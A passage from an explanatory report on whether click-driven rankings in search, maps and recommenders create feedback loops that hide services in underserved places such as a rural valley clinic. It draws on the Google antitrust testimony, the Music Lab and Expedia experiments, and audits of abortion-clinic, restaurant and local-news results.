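The other remedy is to limit how often the system shows any one item. This works indefinitely only if new items arrive at a steady rate or faster, which can happen on a video site but not in a valley with one doctor.

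The paper on citation recommendations by Gupta and colleagues contains a proof about exposure itself. It assumes that a recommender retrains only on citations from its latest recommendations, then divides the next round between fields in proportion to those citations. Suppose researchers receive 60 papers from their own field and cite 80% of them, and 40 papers from other fields and cite 40%. They cite 48 papers from their own field and 16 from the others, so the recommender splits the next round 75 to 25.

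With enough data, the ratio of recommendations between two fields after t rounds is c^t, where c is the ratio of their citation rates. For the machine-learning and physics papers in the earlier example, with rates of 72% and 48%, c is 1.5. Physics would receive 40% of recommendations after one round, 12% after five and less than 2% after ten, although the two fields are equally relevant.

If the system corrects for the difference in exposure, c becomes the ratio of the fields' true relevance. Here that ratio is 1, so the split stays even. The correction makes the competition fairer, but a real difference in relevance still compounds because past success still determines future exposure. If researchers would cite 80% of machine-learning papers and 70% of physics papers, the corrected system would give physics only about 6% of recommendations after 20 rounds.

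### The case that search spreads attention

Researchers worried about a runaway loop in web search long before these proofs. Google ranked pages partly by the links that pointed to them. A page with many links would rank high, so more people would find it, and some would link to it. Critics called the feared result "googlearchy", a web in which a few sites would receive nearly all the traffic.

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, predicted the strength of this loop and compared the prediction with traffic data. They estimated from a crawl of the web that 1% more links moved a page about 1.1% closer to the top of the ranking, and from 7 million AltaVista search queries that a 1% better rank brought about 1.6% more clicks. Multiplied together, these estimates give an elasticity of about 1.8, meaning that 1% more links would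 bring about 1.8% more traffic. If people found pages only by following links, traffic would be proportional to links, an elasticity of 1.

Theories of web growth usually assume that sites gain new links in proportion to their traffic. If so, these figures also measure the strength of the loop, and search would make a borderline loop clearly run away. But across 28,164 sites, the measured elasticity of traffic with respect to links was only about 0.8, in the range where a single figure fitted the data. Popular sites therefore received less traffic than they would have if people had only followed links.

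Fortunato and colleagues' explanation is that most searches are specific. An earlier version of the paper, *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues, 2006), gives the arithmetic. If every search listed a million pages in order of popularity, the top page would get about 4 billion times as many clicks as the last. If the same two pages were first and last in a list of ten, the ratio would be about 40. In a search that matches only one page, popularity makes no difference. Simulations with a realistic mix of long and short lists closely reproduced the measured traffic.

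This is serious evidence against a general runaway because it comes from actual traffic. However, it is a snapshot, so it cannot show whether any site was gaining or losing. The traffic figures come from people with a particular browser toolbar, and they include visits through links and bookmarks as well as searches. Fortunato and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations, such as people preferring to link to pages that search engines rank low. Their model also ranks pages by links rather than clicks.

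People still click mostly near the top of the page. *You are how (and where) you search*, a comparison of web users in Germany and Switzerland, found that the top five results received about 90% of clicks and that more than 97% of search visits ended on the first page. This is compatible with the theory, because different queries put different sites in the top five.

Under the theory, a place with few sites benefits only if queries stay specific. The only news outlet that covers the valley's school board should do well when someone searches for the board by name. A clinic benefits less when a map app answers a search for "doctor" by filling the list with practices in town, because the clinic then loses the advantage of a short list.

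The theory also assumes that a site's chance of matching a query is unrelated to its popularity. That may not hold if small clinics more often have incomplete listings. Even when a specific query leads to a small clinic, few people may search for it. If only three people a month look for the clinic by name, it may get all three clicks and still leave the system with very little evidence about its quality.

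### Popularity rankings that favour a small group

The few-get-richer theory even predicts that a small class of items can rise in a popularity ranking because its fans have so few to choose from. Germano and colleagues tested this with 786 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person chose one cat or dog photo from a list of 20 buttons. The dogs started at the bottom of every list.

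Three dog pictures drew 27% of the clicks and 17 drew 44% when the order stayed fixed. When software sorted the list by popularity, the shares were 71% for three dog pictures and 53% for 17.

Germano and colleagues ran each version of the list only once, with about 100 people, so a few early clicks could have changed the result. The pattern was also uneven. Eight dog pictures drew a 76% share, which the researchers attribute to a chance surplus of dog lovers in that group. In simulations based on the participants' behaviour, three dog pictures still drew a much larger share than 17 did (76% against 46%).

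Whether the effect would rescue the valley clinic depends partly on how people choose when they have no preference. The model assumes that, apart from position, these people are as likely to choose the small class as the large one, so one local clinic listed with four town practices would start with half of their clicks. This is reasonable if people first decide between "local" and "in town" and then choose a doctor, but if they choose directly among the five, the clinic would start with a fifth.

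The pictures also began with equal popularity, while the clinic has three reviews against dozens for each town practice. Low traffic is less of an obstacle. About 100 clicks were enough in the experiment, and the valley produces that many in three months. But the software in the experiment responded to every click, which would make a real ranking very noisy. The effect seems more likely to help a local news outlet, whose readers want something outlets elsewhere do not offer, than a clinic with close substitutes in town.

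Engineers sometimes explore a neglected class by adding random items from it to a list to learn about them. Germano and colleagues also conclude that, if the few-get-richer effect is at work, adding more such items could reduce the total attention the class receives, because the same clicks are spread over more items. Moving an existing item, such as the valley's only clinic, higher in the list avoids that problem.

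### Traffic, memory and outside evidence

A loop that runs away in theory can do so too slowly to matter. In the urn with crime rates of 10% and 11%, if each area starts with ten records, it takes about 30,000 more records on average to reach a two-to-one ratio. A search that draws 30 clicks a month would need about 85 years to collect that many. With so little traffic, the starting counts and early luck matter far more than the gradual drift.

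Loops with a strength above 1 can also take a long time to produce a clear winner. Oliveira proved that with two bins and a strength of 1.5, a hundredfold increase in the number of balls reduces the chance that the bins are still close only about tenfold. But once the bins hold many balls, a lead is very hard to reverse, and a bin with 52% of them will almost certainly never fall back to 51%. Low traffic therefore gives the valley clinic some protection against a new runaway, but little help in overcoming the town practices' existing lead.

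The speed also depends on how quickly the system discards old data. The urn keeps every record, so each new one counts for less than the one before. The recommender in Gupta and colleagues' proof uses only the latest round, and a 10% advantage produces a two-to-one ratio after eight rounds, which would be eight months if the system retrained monthly.

A loop can run away whether or not the system discards old data. Ensign and colleagues report similar results with and without their urn losing 1% of its balls each day. But discarding data is risky when there is little of it. In Gupta and colleagues' model, a category that receives no citations in one round gets no recommendations in the next, and never returns. Keeping data longer makes this less likely, but it also preserves early results that were poor for the clinic by chance. Discarding a bad month's data helps only if new data replaces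 it.

Exploration can supply that evidence, but how quickly depends on traffic. The valley clinic, listed at the bottom of the page, took 20 months to collect ten looks. If the app put it first in two of every 100 searches, ten looks would take about five months. Estimating its appeal with a standard error of 0.05 would require 100 looks, which would take more than four years at that rate. A city clinic with 100 times the traffic would collect 100 looks in about two weeks.

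A specific query can partly make up for this by showing the clinic to the people most likely to want it, but only if someone types it. Referrals, patient numbers and travel distances can provide information about the clinic even in a month when nobody searches. Where searches are rare, this outside evidence may do more to stop a loop than any adjustment to the click data.

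## Do real platforms rank by engagement, and does rank drive engagement?

A visibility loop can exist only if clicks affect rank and rank affects clicks. Companies seldom publish enough for outsiders to check whether clicks affect rank. The most detailed public account comes from an antitrust case, *United States v. Google*, in which Google's engineers explained under oath how its search engine uses clicks. Evidence that rank affects clicks comes mainly from experiments with songs, hotels and other products.

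### How Google's search engine uses clicks

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in web search. His findings of fact included a long passage on what Google learns from its users. He restated and extended those findings in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set the remedies.

Google's click data includes which link a person chooses, how long they hover over it, and whether and how quickly they come back from the page. A quick return suggests that the page disappointed them.

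A system called Navboost adds up these records for each query. Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, described it as "just a giant table". Navboost holds 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, and Bing, Google's biggest competitor, would need about 17.5 years to collect as much. A companion system called Glue covers the rest of the results page, including images and maps. Its records include the searcher's location, what the page displayed and what the person did next. Google can therefore distinguish between a clinic that it showed but people didn't choose and one that it never showed, although it can't be sure that everyone who opened the page looked far enough down to see the clinic.

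Clicks affect rank through signals, which are measurements that engineers combine into a score for each page. Some signals are simple counts, such as how often people clicked on a page after a particular query. The notes in the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) list three fundamental signals of a page's relevance to a query: links from other pages, the words on the page, and clicks. Hyung-Jin Kim defined the click signal by how long people stayed on a page before returning to the results.

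The first link therefore exists in Google's web search, but its strength is unknown because neither document gives the weight of clicks in the final score. Kim described a page-quality score that depends mostly on the website and is largely the same for every query. A clinic with a trustworthy site might score well on it with hardly any visitors, which could offset its shortage of clicks. But he also mentioned a popularity signal that uses data from Google's Chrome browser and would presumably favour the busier practices in town.

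Google also uses clicks before ranking begins, to decide which websites to crawl (fetch copies of) and how often. Its measures of popularity and quality both affect the schedule. If few people visit the valley clinic's website, Google may crawl it less often and take longer to detect that the doctor now offers evening appointments.

The clinic can get around this by sending its hours to Google directly. Google keeps facts about local businesses in a separate database, which it fills mainly from vendors but also from business owners and users. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that this database is not directly derived from clicks and queries, and for that reason refused to make Google share it with rivals.

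Most of the testimony was about general web search, so it does not establish how Google Maps orders a list of doctors. But Google's own expert wrote that Glue helps determine whether a feature appears on the results page and where. Since Glue covers maps, past clicks probably affect how easily people find the map, even if they do not affect the order of the clinics in it.

### What 13 months of memory would do for the clinic

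The earlier examples used only one month of clicks to estimate the clinic's appeal, so the estimate was very noisy. A 13-month table would make it much less noisy. The figures below assume the clinic's true appeal is 0.5, the system knows exactly who looked, and the city clinic's query gets 100 times as much traffic.

| Clinic and position | Looks in 13 months | Standard error of estimated appeal |
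|---|---|---|
| Valley, fifth place | 130 | 0.04 |
| Valley, bottom of the page | 6 or 7 | 0.20 |
| City, fifth place | 13,000 | 0.004 |
| City, bottom of the page | 650 | 0.02 |

When the valley clinic is in fifth place, its advantage of 0.1 over the national directory is now more than twice the standard error, so one unlucky month would rarely hide it. When the clinic is at the bottom of the page, the estimate is still nearly useless after more than a year.

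Google has also developed signals that need less click data. One of them, RankEmbed, is a deep-learning model that matches queries to pages by meaning, even when they share few words. Google trains it on scores from human raters and a sample of 70 days of search logs. Lehman testified that it uses a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models needed and gives better results. Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search, said it was particularly helpful for rare queries.

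This should weaken the loop in places like the valley. A model can learn from millions of city searches that "GP taking new patients" and "family doctor, open list" mean nearly the same thing, and apply this to a query it has never seen. But it cannot learn from those searches whether people in the valley like their doctor. It also still learns from clicks, so it may inherit some of their position bias. Mehta found in 2024 that language models had reduced the need for user data without replacing that data, and he reached the same conclusion in 2025.

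### The experts' dispute

Both sides hired experts to estimate how much user data improves Google's results. Google's expert, Edward Fox, took a frozen copy of the search engine, retrained parts of it on less user data, and compared the results. He measured quality with a score that Google calculates from human ratings of the top five results. The first result counts most, five times as much as the fifth.

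The extra data improved the score by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117, so the true effect could have been zero. Google led Bing by 3.924 points on the same measure. On these figures, user data explained only about 3% of Google's lead. For scale, Nayak told the court that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point.

Douglas Oard, the government's expert, disputed almost every part of the comparison in *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023). He pointed out that Google had retrained only six components, which it chose for their expected effect on the ordinary web links rather than on the index, spelling correction or features such as images. Fox never stated that Google had retrained Glue. This matters for a clinic because a search for a doctor often brings up a map, and the experiment may have left out much of what clicks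 contribute to that part of the page.

Oard also argued that Fox had overstated the gap between the two search engines, which made user data's contribution look smaller by comparison. Google trains some components to do well on the human ratings used to measure that gap, while Bing does not. One method that Google used to collect Bing's results did not give Bing the searcher's location, which puts Bing at a disadvantage on a query like "doctor near me".

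Oard's most important objection for thinly searched places is to averaging across all queries. When he separated common queries from rare ones in Fox's results, he found a "substantial effect" on the rare ones, but the figures are blacked out in the public version of his slides. For illustration, if a third of the test queries were rare and user data made no difference to the others, an average gain of 0.113 would mean a gain of about 0.34 for the rare queries, or roughly two-thirds of a Wikipedia.

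Fox argued that extra data brings diminishing returns. Oard replied that the returns don't vanish, and that the benefits continue for longer with rare queries and finely divided locations. That is plausible, since a model with enough clicks for a country may have almost none for one valley, but his public slides include no measurement of the effect of location.

The two experts argued mostly about whether clicks make results better. A visibility loop is a slightly different issue, because results can improve on average while one good clinic stays hidden. Fox's experiment tested a single reduction in data and did not follow the system through many rounds of learning from its own rankings, so even a perfect version could not have shown whether a small loss grows.

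### Rare queries and small places

Google uses the term "long tail" for queries it sees rarely or only once. According to an internal document, these make up about a third of its searches but 90% of distinct queries. An analysis of 3.7 million distinct phrases searched over seven days found that 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

Local queries tend to belong to the long tail of rare queries because the right answer depends on where the searcher is. A search for "best restaurants near me" needs different answers in different towns. Mikhail Parakhin, a Microsoft executive who testified about Bing, said that even small changes in location can change the results dramatically, and that the rarer and more specific a query is, the more likely it is to benefit from extra data. Microsoft stood to gain from a ruling that Google should share its data, but independent research broadly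 supports his claim about rare queries.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, studied Cliqz, a small German search engine that has since closed. For popular queries, its results were about as good as Google's. Google's overall lead came from rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic in the study's data. This share is far above Google's figure of a third, probably because the two sources defined "rare" differently.

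Their next experiment is easier to interpret than Fox's because they kept the whole algorithm fixed and varied only the data. They drew 1,000 queries from each of five groups and collected the results with 12 different amounts of data on past searches, which gave 60,000 sets of results (*Details on the Cliqz experiment*, 2025). More data led to better results for rare queries. However, the results were not personalised, so the experiment does not test how a search engine learns about particular places.

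A query's first few clicks seem to improve its results the most. Liu, McAfee and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Effects in Web Search*, tracked queries that were new to the browsing logs of two major search engines and grew to between 1,000 and 2,000 clicks in a year. Ranking quality improved as clicks accumulated, fastest at the start. At 33 clicks a month, the valley's search for a doctor would take between two and a half and five years to collect 1,000 to 2,000 clicks.

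In a study of desktop searches, Hunt Allcott and colleagues calculated that access to Google's data would raise the share of Bing results that people click on from 23.5% to 24.8%. This estimate is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that more data will fix poor results, though Mehta thought the gain might be larger on phones, where Bing has much less data of its own.

All these studies show what a search engine loses when it has few clicks, but not that it ranks a rarely clicked clinic lower each year. A shortage of data could equally leave the clinic where it started, high or low, because the system has too little evidence to move it.

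Mehta described a loop between companies. Google's better results attract more searchers, whose clicks improve its results. Smaller search engines attract fewer searchers and risk what he called "a downward spiral of scale and revenue". This reasoning resembles that of a visibility loop, but a rural clinic could rank low on Google even if Google had no rivals, and high on a struggling search engine that ranked by distance.

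### The remedies and the appeal

In September 2025, Mehta ordered Google to share the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors at least twice, though Google can keep the models themselves secret. The order is meant to help rival search engines, especially with rare queries, and does not change how Google ranks results.

The court finalised the order in December 2025. Law360's *UNITED STATES OF AMERICA et al v. GOOGLE LLC* records that Google appealed in January 2026 and that the Justice Department and the states appealed in February, seeking stronger remedies. In May, Mehta refused to pause the data sharing but said Google could ask again once a competitor was ready to receive data. The Justice Department filed its final brief in October, and both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority'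 For Search Appeal*. The appeal was still undecided in early December 2026.

Google's appeal is about whether it broke the law. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) argues on the company's behalf that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to". Even if the appeals court agrees, the testimony of Google's engineers will still be good evidence that the company uses clicks to rank pages.

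### Songs in parallel worlds

To find out whether rank affects clicks, researchers need to change the order of results for reasons unrelated to quality and see whether people's choices change. Observing that the top result gets the most clicks is not enough, since it may be at the top because it is the best.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, using a website called Music Lab. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could choose a song, listen to it, rate it and download it for free.

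The website randomly assigned each visitor to one of two conditions. In the independent condition, people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other, they also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. The worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, so a song's success could differ between them only because of chance and the way people responded to earlier downloads.

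The first experiment had 7,149 participants and displayed the songs in a grid in random order, so popular songs got no advantage from their position. The second had 7,192 participants and listed the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. In the second experiment, downloads therefore determined rank and rank affected later downloads, which made it a complete visibility loop with real people.

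Popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, when people could see the counts. Success also became harder to predict, because different songs did well in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, where the website ranked the songs. "Lockdown" by 52metro came 26th of 48 in the independent condition, first in one world and 40th in another.

Quality still mattered. The best songs, judged by downloads in the independent condition, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Songs in between could have almost any result. If the same is true of clinics, the loop is most dangerous for good but unexceptional ones, which might have thrived after a luckier start.

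People in the second experiment saw download counts as well, so position was not the only influence. Comparing it with the first experiment gives some idea of what ranking added, but the layout also changed from a grid to a column, and the participants were different. The stakes were also lower than in choosing a doctor, since a bad song wastes only three minutes, so people may look further down a list of clinics.

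In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) let 12,207 people download songs and, in some groups, secretly reversed the popularity ranking partway through. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. Some of the best songs recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall in the groups with reversed rankings. This gives some reassurance that a very good item can climb back from the bottom, but these songs had thousands of visitors who could all see the whole list, while the valley has only 100 searches a month.

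### Hotels in random order

Hotels resemble clinics more closely than songs do. They have locations, prices and reviews, and a bad choice matters more than it does with a song. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used data from Expedia, a travel site that had shown some searchers its usual list of hotels and others a random order. In the random lists, a hotel in first place was on average no better than one in tenth.

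Higher-placed hotels got more clicks, so rank drives engagement on a real platform where people spend their own money. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position did not affect whether they booked it. This fits the examination model, since people did not seem to treat a high rank as a reason to book.

The effect of position was also smaller than earlier estimates from data without random ordering. Ursu estimated that moving down one place was equivalent, on average, to a $1.92 price increase. The earlier estimates probably combined the effect of position with that of the quality of the hotels at the top, much as Thumbtack's early method exaggerated position bias.

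A company that wants to avoid a loop could compare providers by appointments per click instead of total appointments. Suppose the valley clinic gets five clicks a month and two of them lead to appointments, while a practice in town gets 28 clicks and seven appointments. The town practice has more than three times as many appointments, but the clinic has more per click, at 40% against 25%. If clinics work like Expedia's hotels, the clinic's low position will not have distorted that rate. However, a rate based on five clicks a month will be very noisy, and the clinic still loses the patients who never saw it.

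The hotel data contain only searches in which someone clicked on at least one hotel, so they cannot show how many people gave up when the list was poor. People who click on a hotel far down the list may be unusually determined to book, which could hide a small effect of position on bookings. Ursu also did not study whether Expedia used these clicks to change its later rankings.

Thumbtack comes closer to documenting both links. It ranks professionals partly by past contacts and has measured how position affects those contacts. However, it corrects for position, so it is evidence that the components of a loop exist on a real platform but doesn't show that the loop itself exists.

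### When personalised rankings spread attention

Two large field experiments found that learning from clicks made attention less concentrated on a few popular items overall, even though clicks can affect rank and rank can affect clicks. However, each experiment compared the learning system with a list of items that were already popular.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette et al., 2020) describes an experiment with podcast recommendations on Spotify. One group of users received recommendations based on the music they had listened to. The other received podcasts that were popular among people of similar age and background. Personalisation increased the number of podcasts people streamed by 28.9%. It also made each person's choices 11.5% less diverse on average, but the choices of all users taken together became 6.0% more diverse, because users differed more from one another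 in what they streamed.

A podcast with a small, devoted audience could benefit from that pattern. Similarly, a map app that identified people who wanted a nearby doctor could show them the valley clinic and show everyone else the town practices. The clinic would then gain patients without rising in an overall ranking.

The experiment also changed what people streamed in parts of the app that did not show the recommendations. This makes engagement harder to interpret. If someone finds a clinic in a ranked list and later searches for it by name, the second search looks like independent evidence of demand, although the ranking helped cause it.

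Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov studied a similar change at Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*. Wayfair randomly assigned some shoppers to a ranking tailored to their earlier behaviour and others to a standard ranking based on bestsellers. Shoppers who saw the personalised ranking looked at more products and bought more. Their purchases also shifted towards niche items, which a bestseller ranking tends to place far down the page.

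These results seem to conflict with the North American retail test described earlier, in which a recommender helped popular products more than niche ones, but at least part of the difference comes from the comparison groups. The alternative was no recommender in the retail test and a list of popular items at Spotify and Wayfair. Such a list concentrates attention about as much as a recommendation can. A personalised system can therefore spread attention more widely than a bestseller list and still show popular items more than their relevance warrants.

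Neither experiment was designed to follow items through repeated rounds of retraining, and neither involved a shortage of supply or users. Spotify and Wayfair also had a long record of each person's tastes, which a map app often lacks. Few people search for a new doctor often enough to leave such a record. The most useful information the app has about someone in the valley may be their location, which it can use to rank the local clinic higher without waiting for clicks.

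## What have audits found in underserved areas?

Audits have found that searches return fewer useful results in several kinds of underserved areas. Much of the gap reflects where services and searchers are located, but some searches also omit services that exist. None of the audits described here recorded both clicks and later rankings, so none observed a complete feedback loop on a live platform.

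### Abortion clinics on Google

About 90% of US counties had no abortion clinic in 2014, so many people seeking an abortion had to look beyond their own area. To test what Google would show them, Mejova, Gracyk and Robertson (2022), in *Googling for Abortion*, ran ten queries, including "abortion clinic" and "abortion cost", from 467 locations across all 50 states. They repeated the searches every Monday for 14 weeks, from October 2019 to January 2020, and recorded the businesses that Google listed beside a map, at most three per page.

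Some of these businesses are crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having an abortion. They do not provide abortions, and some say so only in small print. The researchers identified each business from existing lists and its own website. The United States had about 4,000 of these centres and only about 800 abortion clinics, but abortion clinics made up 79.4% of the map results and the centres 6.9%. Most of the other results were other clinics. An earlier audit of 68 large cities, in 2016 and 2017, found that the centres' share was 21.7%, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because the later audit also covered rural areas.

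Google usually showed the nearest clinic too, or one close to it. Mejova and colleagues compared its results with a research group's confidential list of clinics. In 86.9% of query sessions, each covering one location's searches on one day, the nearest clinic that Google showed was within five miles of the nearest one on the list. The gap exceeded 50 miles in 2.5% of sessions.

The list's compilers found clinics through search engines, so a clinic that search engines never showed could be missing from both the list and the results. However, the list's state totals closely matched a separate count that also drew on a survey of doctors and on health department records.

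Poorer and more rural places still got fewer clinic results. On average, a location's ten searches returned about 14 clinic results out of a possible 30. A place whose income was one standard deviation below average got about 1.5 fewer, and a place one standard deviation more rural than average got about 0.4 fewer. Searches from more rural places also returned fewer crisis pregnancy centres.

These estimates adjust for the number of clinics in each state, but not for how far away the clinics are. Even a perfect search engine would return few results for a rural county across the state from the only clinic. The differences by income and rurality may therefore reflect a shortage of nearby clinics rather than a fault in the ranking.

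Joplin, Missouri, is harder to explain this way. It was the only one of the 467 locations where Google never listed an abortion clinic. A third of its map results were crisis pregnancy centres and the rest were other clinics, although an abortion clinic was operating about 70 miles away in Fayetteville, Arkansas. Google may limit how far away a listed business can be, but it listed more distant clinics for people elsewhere, since clinic results across the audit averaged 73 miles away. Someone in Joplin could reasonably have concluded that care was scarcer than it was.

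The wording of a search also affected whether map results appeared. In this audit, a search for "abortion clinic" brought them up 89.2% of the time, but adding a place name cut that to 45.1%. In theory, a scarce clinic should be easiest to find when people name its town. A clinic could still have appeared among the ordinary web links, which the researchers did not analyse.

### A software update that helped low-supply states

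Partway through the audit, between 28 October and 11 November 2019, the share of abortion clinics in the results rose by about 5%. Google had announced on 25 October that its search engine was using BERT, a language model that helps it interpret queries.

The improvement was larger in states with fewer clinics per person, where searches gained an average of 1.27 clinic results and lost an average of 0.37 crisis pregnancy centre results. In the other states, they gained 0.73 and lost 0.06. Mejova and colleagues acknowledge that the link to BERT is speculation. Another possible cause is that 188 abortion clinics changed their business category on Google during the study, mostly in October.

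Whatever the cause, the gap between high-supply and low-supply states narrowed during the 14 weeks. This shows that a company can change the visibility of scarce services within weeks, without waiting for anyone to click on them. It doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because a decline could take years and a software update could hide it.

Mejova and colleagues cite O'Neil and warn of a visibility loop that starts when people wrongly conclude that there are no clinics to use. They had no data on clicks or visits, so they did not test whether this loop occurs. Their measurements mainly support the view that search results reflect a scarcity of clinics, although the results for Joplin, for example, exaggerate it.

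The figures also predate June 2022, when the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Many clinics have since closed or moved, and none of the later audits described here repeats these searches.

### Restaurants away from the crowds

Two audits of restaurants and hotels examined a different disadvantage, that of being in a part of a city that few people visit. In *Analyzing 'Near Me' Services*, Banerjee, Patro and colleagues (2020) collected restaurant results from Google and Yelp, and hotel results from Booking.com, by searching from 1,560 points in New York and 899 in San Francisco. They estimated each point's popularity from check-ins on the app Foursquare.

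To account for position bias, the researchers used data from the hotel site Trivago, where each position drew about 14% fewer clicks than the one above it. They applied this rate of decline to the rankings they had collected, gave more weight to searches from popular places, and compared each business's total exposure with its average rating.

On all three platforms, businesses farther from the searcher tended to rank lower. Ratings mattered less than one might expect. Among New York restaurants whose exposure on Google was in the top or bottom quarter, 48% of the highly rated ones were in the top quarter, compared with 40% of the others. That calculation treated all locations as equally popular. When Banerjee and colleagues accounted for differences in popularity, some top-rated restaurants in quiet areas got less exposure than lower-rated ones near busy landmarks.

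They call this exposure bias because they think exposure should be proportional to quality. That standard is debatable for a "near me" search, because the person has asked for somewhere close. It also combines two problems, low rank and few searchers. Suppose the valley clinic comes first in all 100 of the valley's monthly searches, while a city practice comes tenth in 10,000 searches. On the Trivago curve, the city practice gets about 25 times as much exposure as the clinic. No change to the valley's rankings could close that gap, since the clinic is already first.

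The audit is therefore best read as evidence that exposure reflects where people search. It would support the stronger claim, that rankings exaggerate the disadvantage of quiet places, only if searchers were willing to travel farther for a better meal. Banerjee and colleagues did not analyze changes over time.

*Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness* (Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues, 2025) looked at rankings for whole cities, where the searcher's distance matters less. It used Yelp's restaurant rankings in nine US cities, collected twice a day for 15 days in March 2023. Each city's list contained 271 to 353 restaurants. In each collected ranking, a restaurant scored 1 for exposure if it ranked first, 0.29 if it ranked tenth, 0.15 if it ranked 100th, and zero if it was missing.

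Restaurants in hotspots (groups of at least six restaurants close together) had higher exposure in all nine cities. Across the combined data, their exposure was 0.023 higher after adjusting for star rating, number of reviews and amenities. A difference of that size would move a restaurant from 100th place to about 54th, but only from tenth to eighth. An extra star raised exposure by less than half as much.

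The method may overstate the advantage. Singhal and colleagues identified hotspots from the restaurants in Yelp's own lists, so a busy street counted as a hotspot only if Yelp already listed at least six restaurants there. However, adjusting for reviews could hide part of a loop, because a good location could improve a restaurant's rank partly by bringing it more reviews.

The link between hotspots and neighbourhood demographics varied by city. In Chicago, hotspots were more common in wealthy and highly educated neighbourhoods, but in San Jose they had no significant link with any of the demographic measures. The results at least partially supported a link in four other cities, but did not support one in Corpus Christi, Los Angeles or Seattle. A ranking that favours hotspots can therefore disadvantage poor neighbourhoods in one city and not in another.

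In the same audit, Singhal and colleagues also tested Yelp's review filter by comparing about 708,000 recommended reviews with 179,000 that Yelp had moved to a less visible page. The recommended reviews came from people with a median of 21 Yelp friends and 24 reviews, compared with no friends and two reviews for the others. Even after adjustments for length, spelling, tone and estimated likelihood of being fake, reviews were more likely to be recommended if their writers had more friends and reviews.

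The filter may set aside some of the valley clinic's three reviews if they come from patients who rarely use Yelp, whereas a city practice is more likely to attract habitual reviewers. Filtering has a good purpose, since fake reviews are easy to post from new accounts, but losing even one review can hurt a business that has only three.

Singhal and colleagues warn of a "discriminatory feedback loop". Their results are consistent with one, but 15 days is too short to see a loop develop, and they did not measure clicks or visits. At most, the audit supports the claim that rankings exaggerate existing differences between neighbourhoods.

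### Local outlets on Google News

A local newspaper has fewer close substitutes than a clinic, which should help it in search results. Academic researchers and an economist at Google have long disagreed about whether it does on Google News.

Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes (2020), in *Auditing local news presence on Google News*, collected 12.29 million results from searches covering every US county. Half of the 32 search topics were local, such as "mayor", and half were of general interest, such as "Syria". National outlets dominated the results except when the topic was local.

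*How Google is hurting local news* (Lelkes, Fischer and Jaidka, 2020) reports that the number of local outlets in a county made no difference to the chance of seeing one in Google results. The chance was the same in places with no local outlets as in large cities with many. The paper also reports that in a search for "early voting" shortly before the 2020 election, when many people would have wanted to know where and when they could vote, only 20% of the top ten results came from local outlets.

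Counties with no outlets showed no gap in local results compared with other counties, which is hard to reconcile with any of the three claims about underserved areas. If results simply reflected scarcity, counties with no outlets should have shown fewer local results, and if rankings exaggerated scarcity, they should have shown even fewer. One likely reason for the lack of a gap is that a "local" outlet did not have to be in the searcher's own county. A place with no newspaper could still get stories from a paper two counties away, which might make it look better served than it is. The statistic also doesn't measure whether a county's only outlet appeared in searches from that county.

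Magnusson (2021), a Google employee writing on his own behalf, argued in *Local News in Google News* that the audit had made Google News look far more unequal than it was. Much of his criticism concerns the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every outlet appears equally often and close to 1 when one outlet appears almost every time. Fischer and colleagues had calculated it for the whole country, so a Sacramento newspaper's absence from weather searches in Boston counted as inequality, even though its forecast would be irrelevant there.

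When Magnusson calculated the coefficient separately for each county and took the average, the coefficient fell from 0.668 to 0.289 for local topics and from 0.807 to 0.456 for general topics. He also read from the audit's charts that local outlets supplied at least half of the first five results for every local topic except weather, where their share was just under half.

Magnusson's correction is reasonable and can detect an outlet that appears too seldom. But as he notes, it omits any outlet that never appears in a county's results. If Google News never showed the valley's newspaper, the valley's score would not rise. He doubts that this matters much, since an outlet might be absent because it has published nothing relevant.

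In August 2022, the journal that published the audit printed Magnusson's comment with a reply from Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes. The remaining disagreement is partly about what people want from a general search. Someone who types "abortion" or "taxes" might want national politics or a change in state law, and the audit has no data on which results people clicked.

Lelkes and colleagues report that outlets with more money and larger audiences were more likely to appear. A visibility loop could produce that pattern, but so could the fact that large newsrooms publish more stories on more subjects. In the Annenberg School's *Google News Prioritizes National Media over Local*, Lelkes said he did not think Google had deliberately designed its algorithm to favour large newspapers. The audit is evidence that results on general topics favour national outlets, but it offers little support for the idea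 that places with few outlets get worse results than places with many.

### Restaurants that chatbots never name

People increasingly ask chatbots where to eat, and a chatbot usually names a few places instead of a long list. The large language models behind these chatbots learn mostly from text rather than click data, so they may have little information about a restaurant that few people have written about.

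Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, tested five models from OpenAI, Google and Meta across 304 neighbourhoods in Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each query asked for ten restaurants and described one of 320 invented users, who differed in age, income, sex and where they lived. They ran nearly a million queries.

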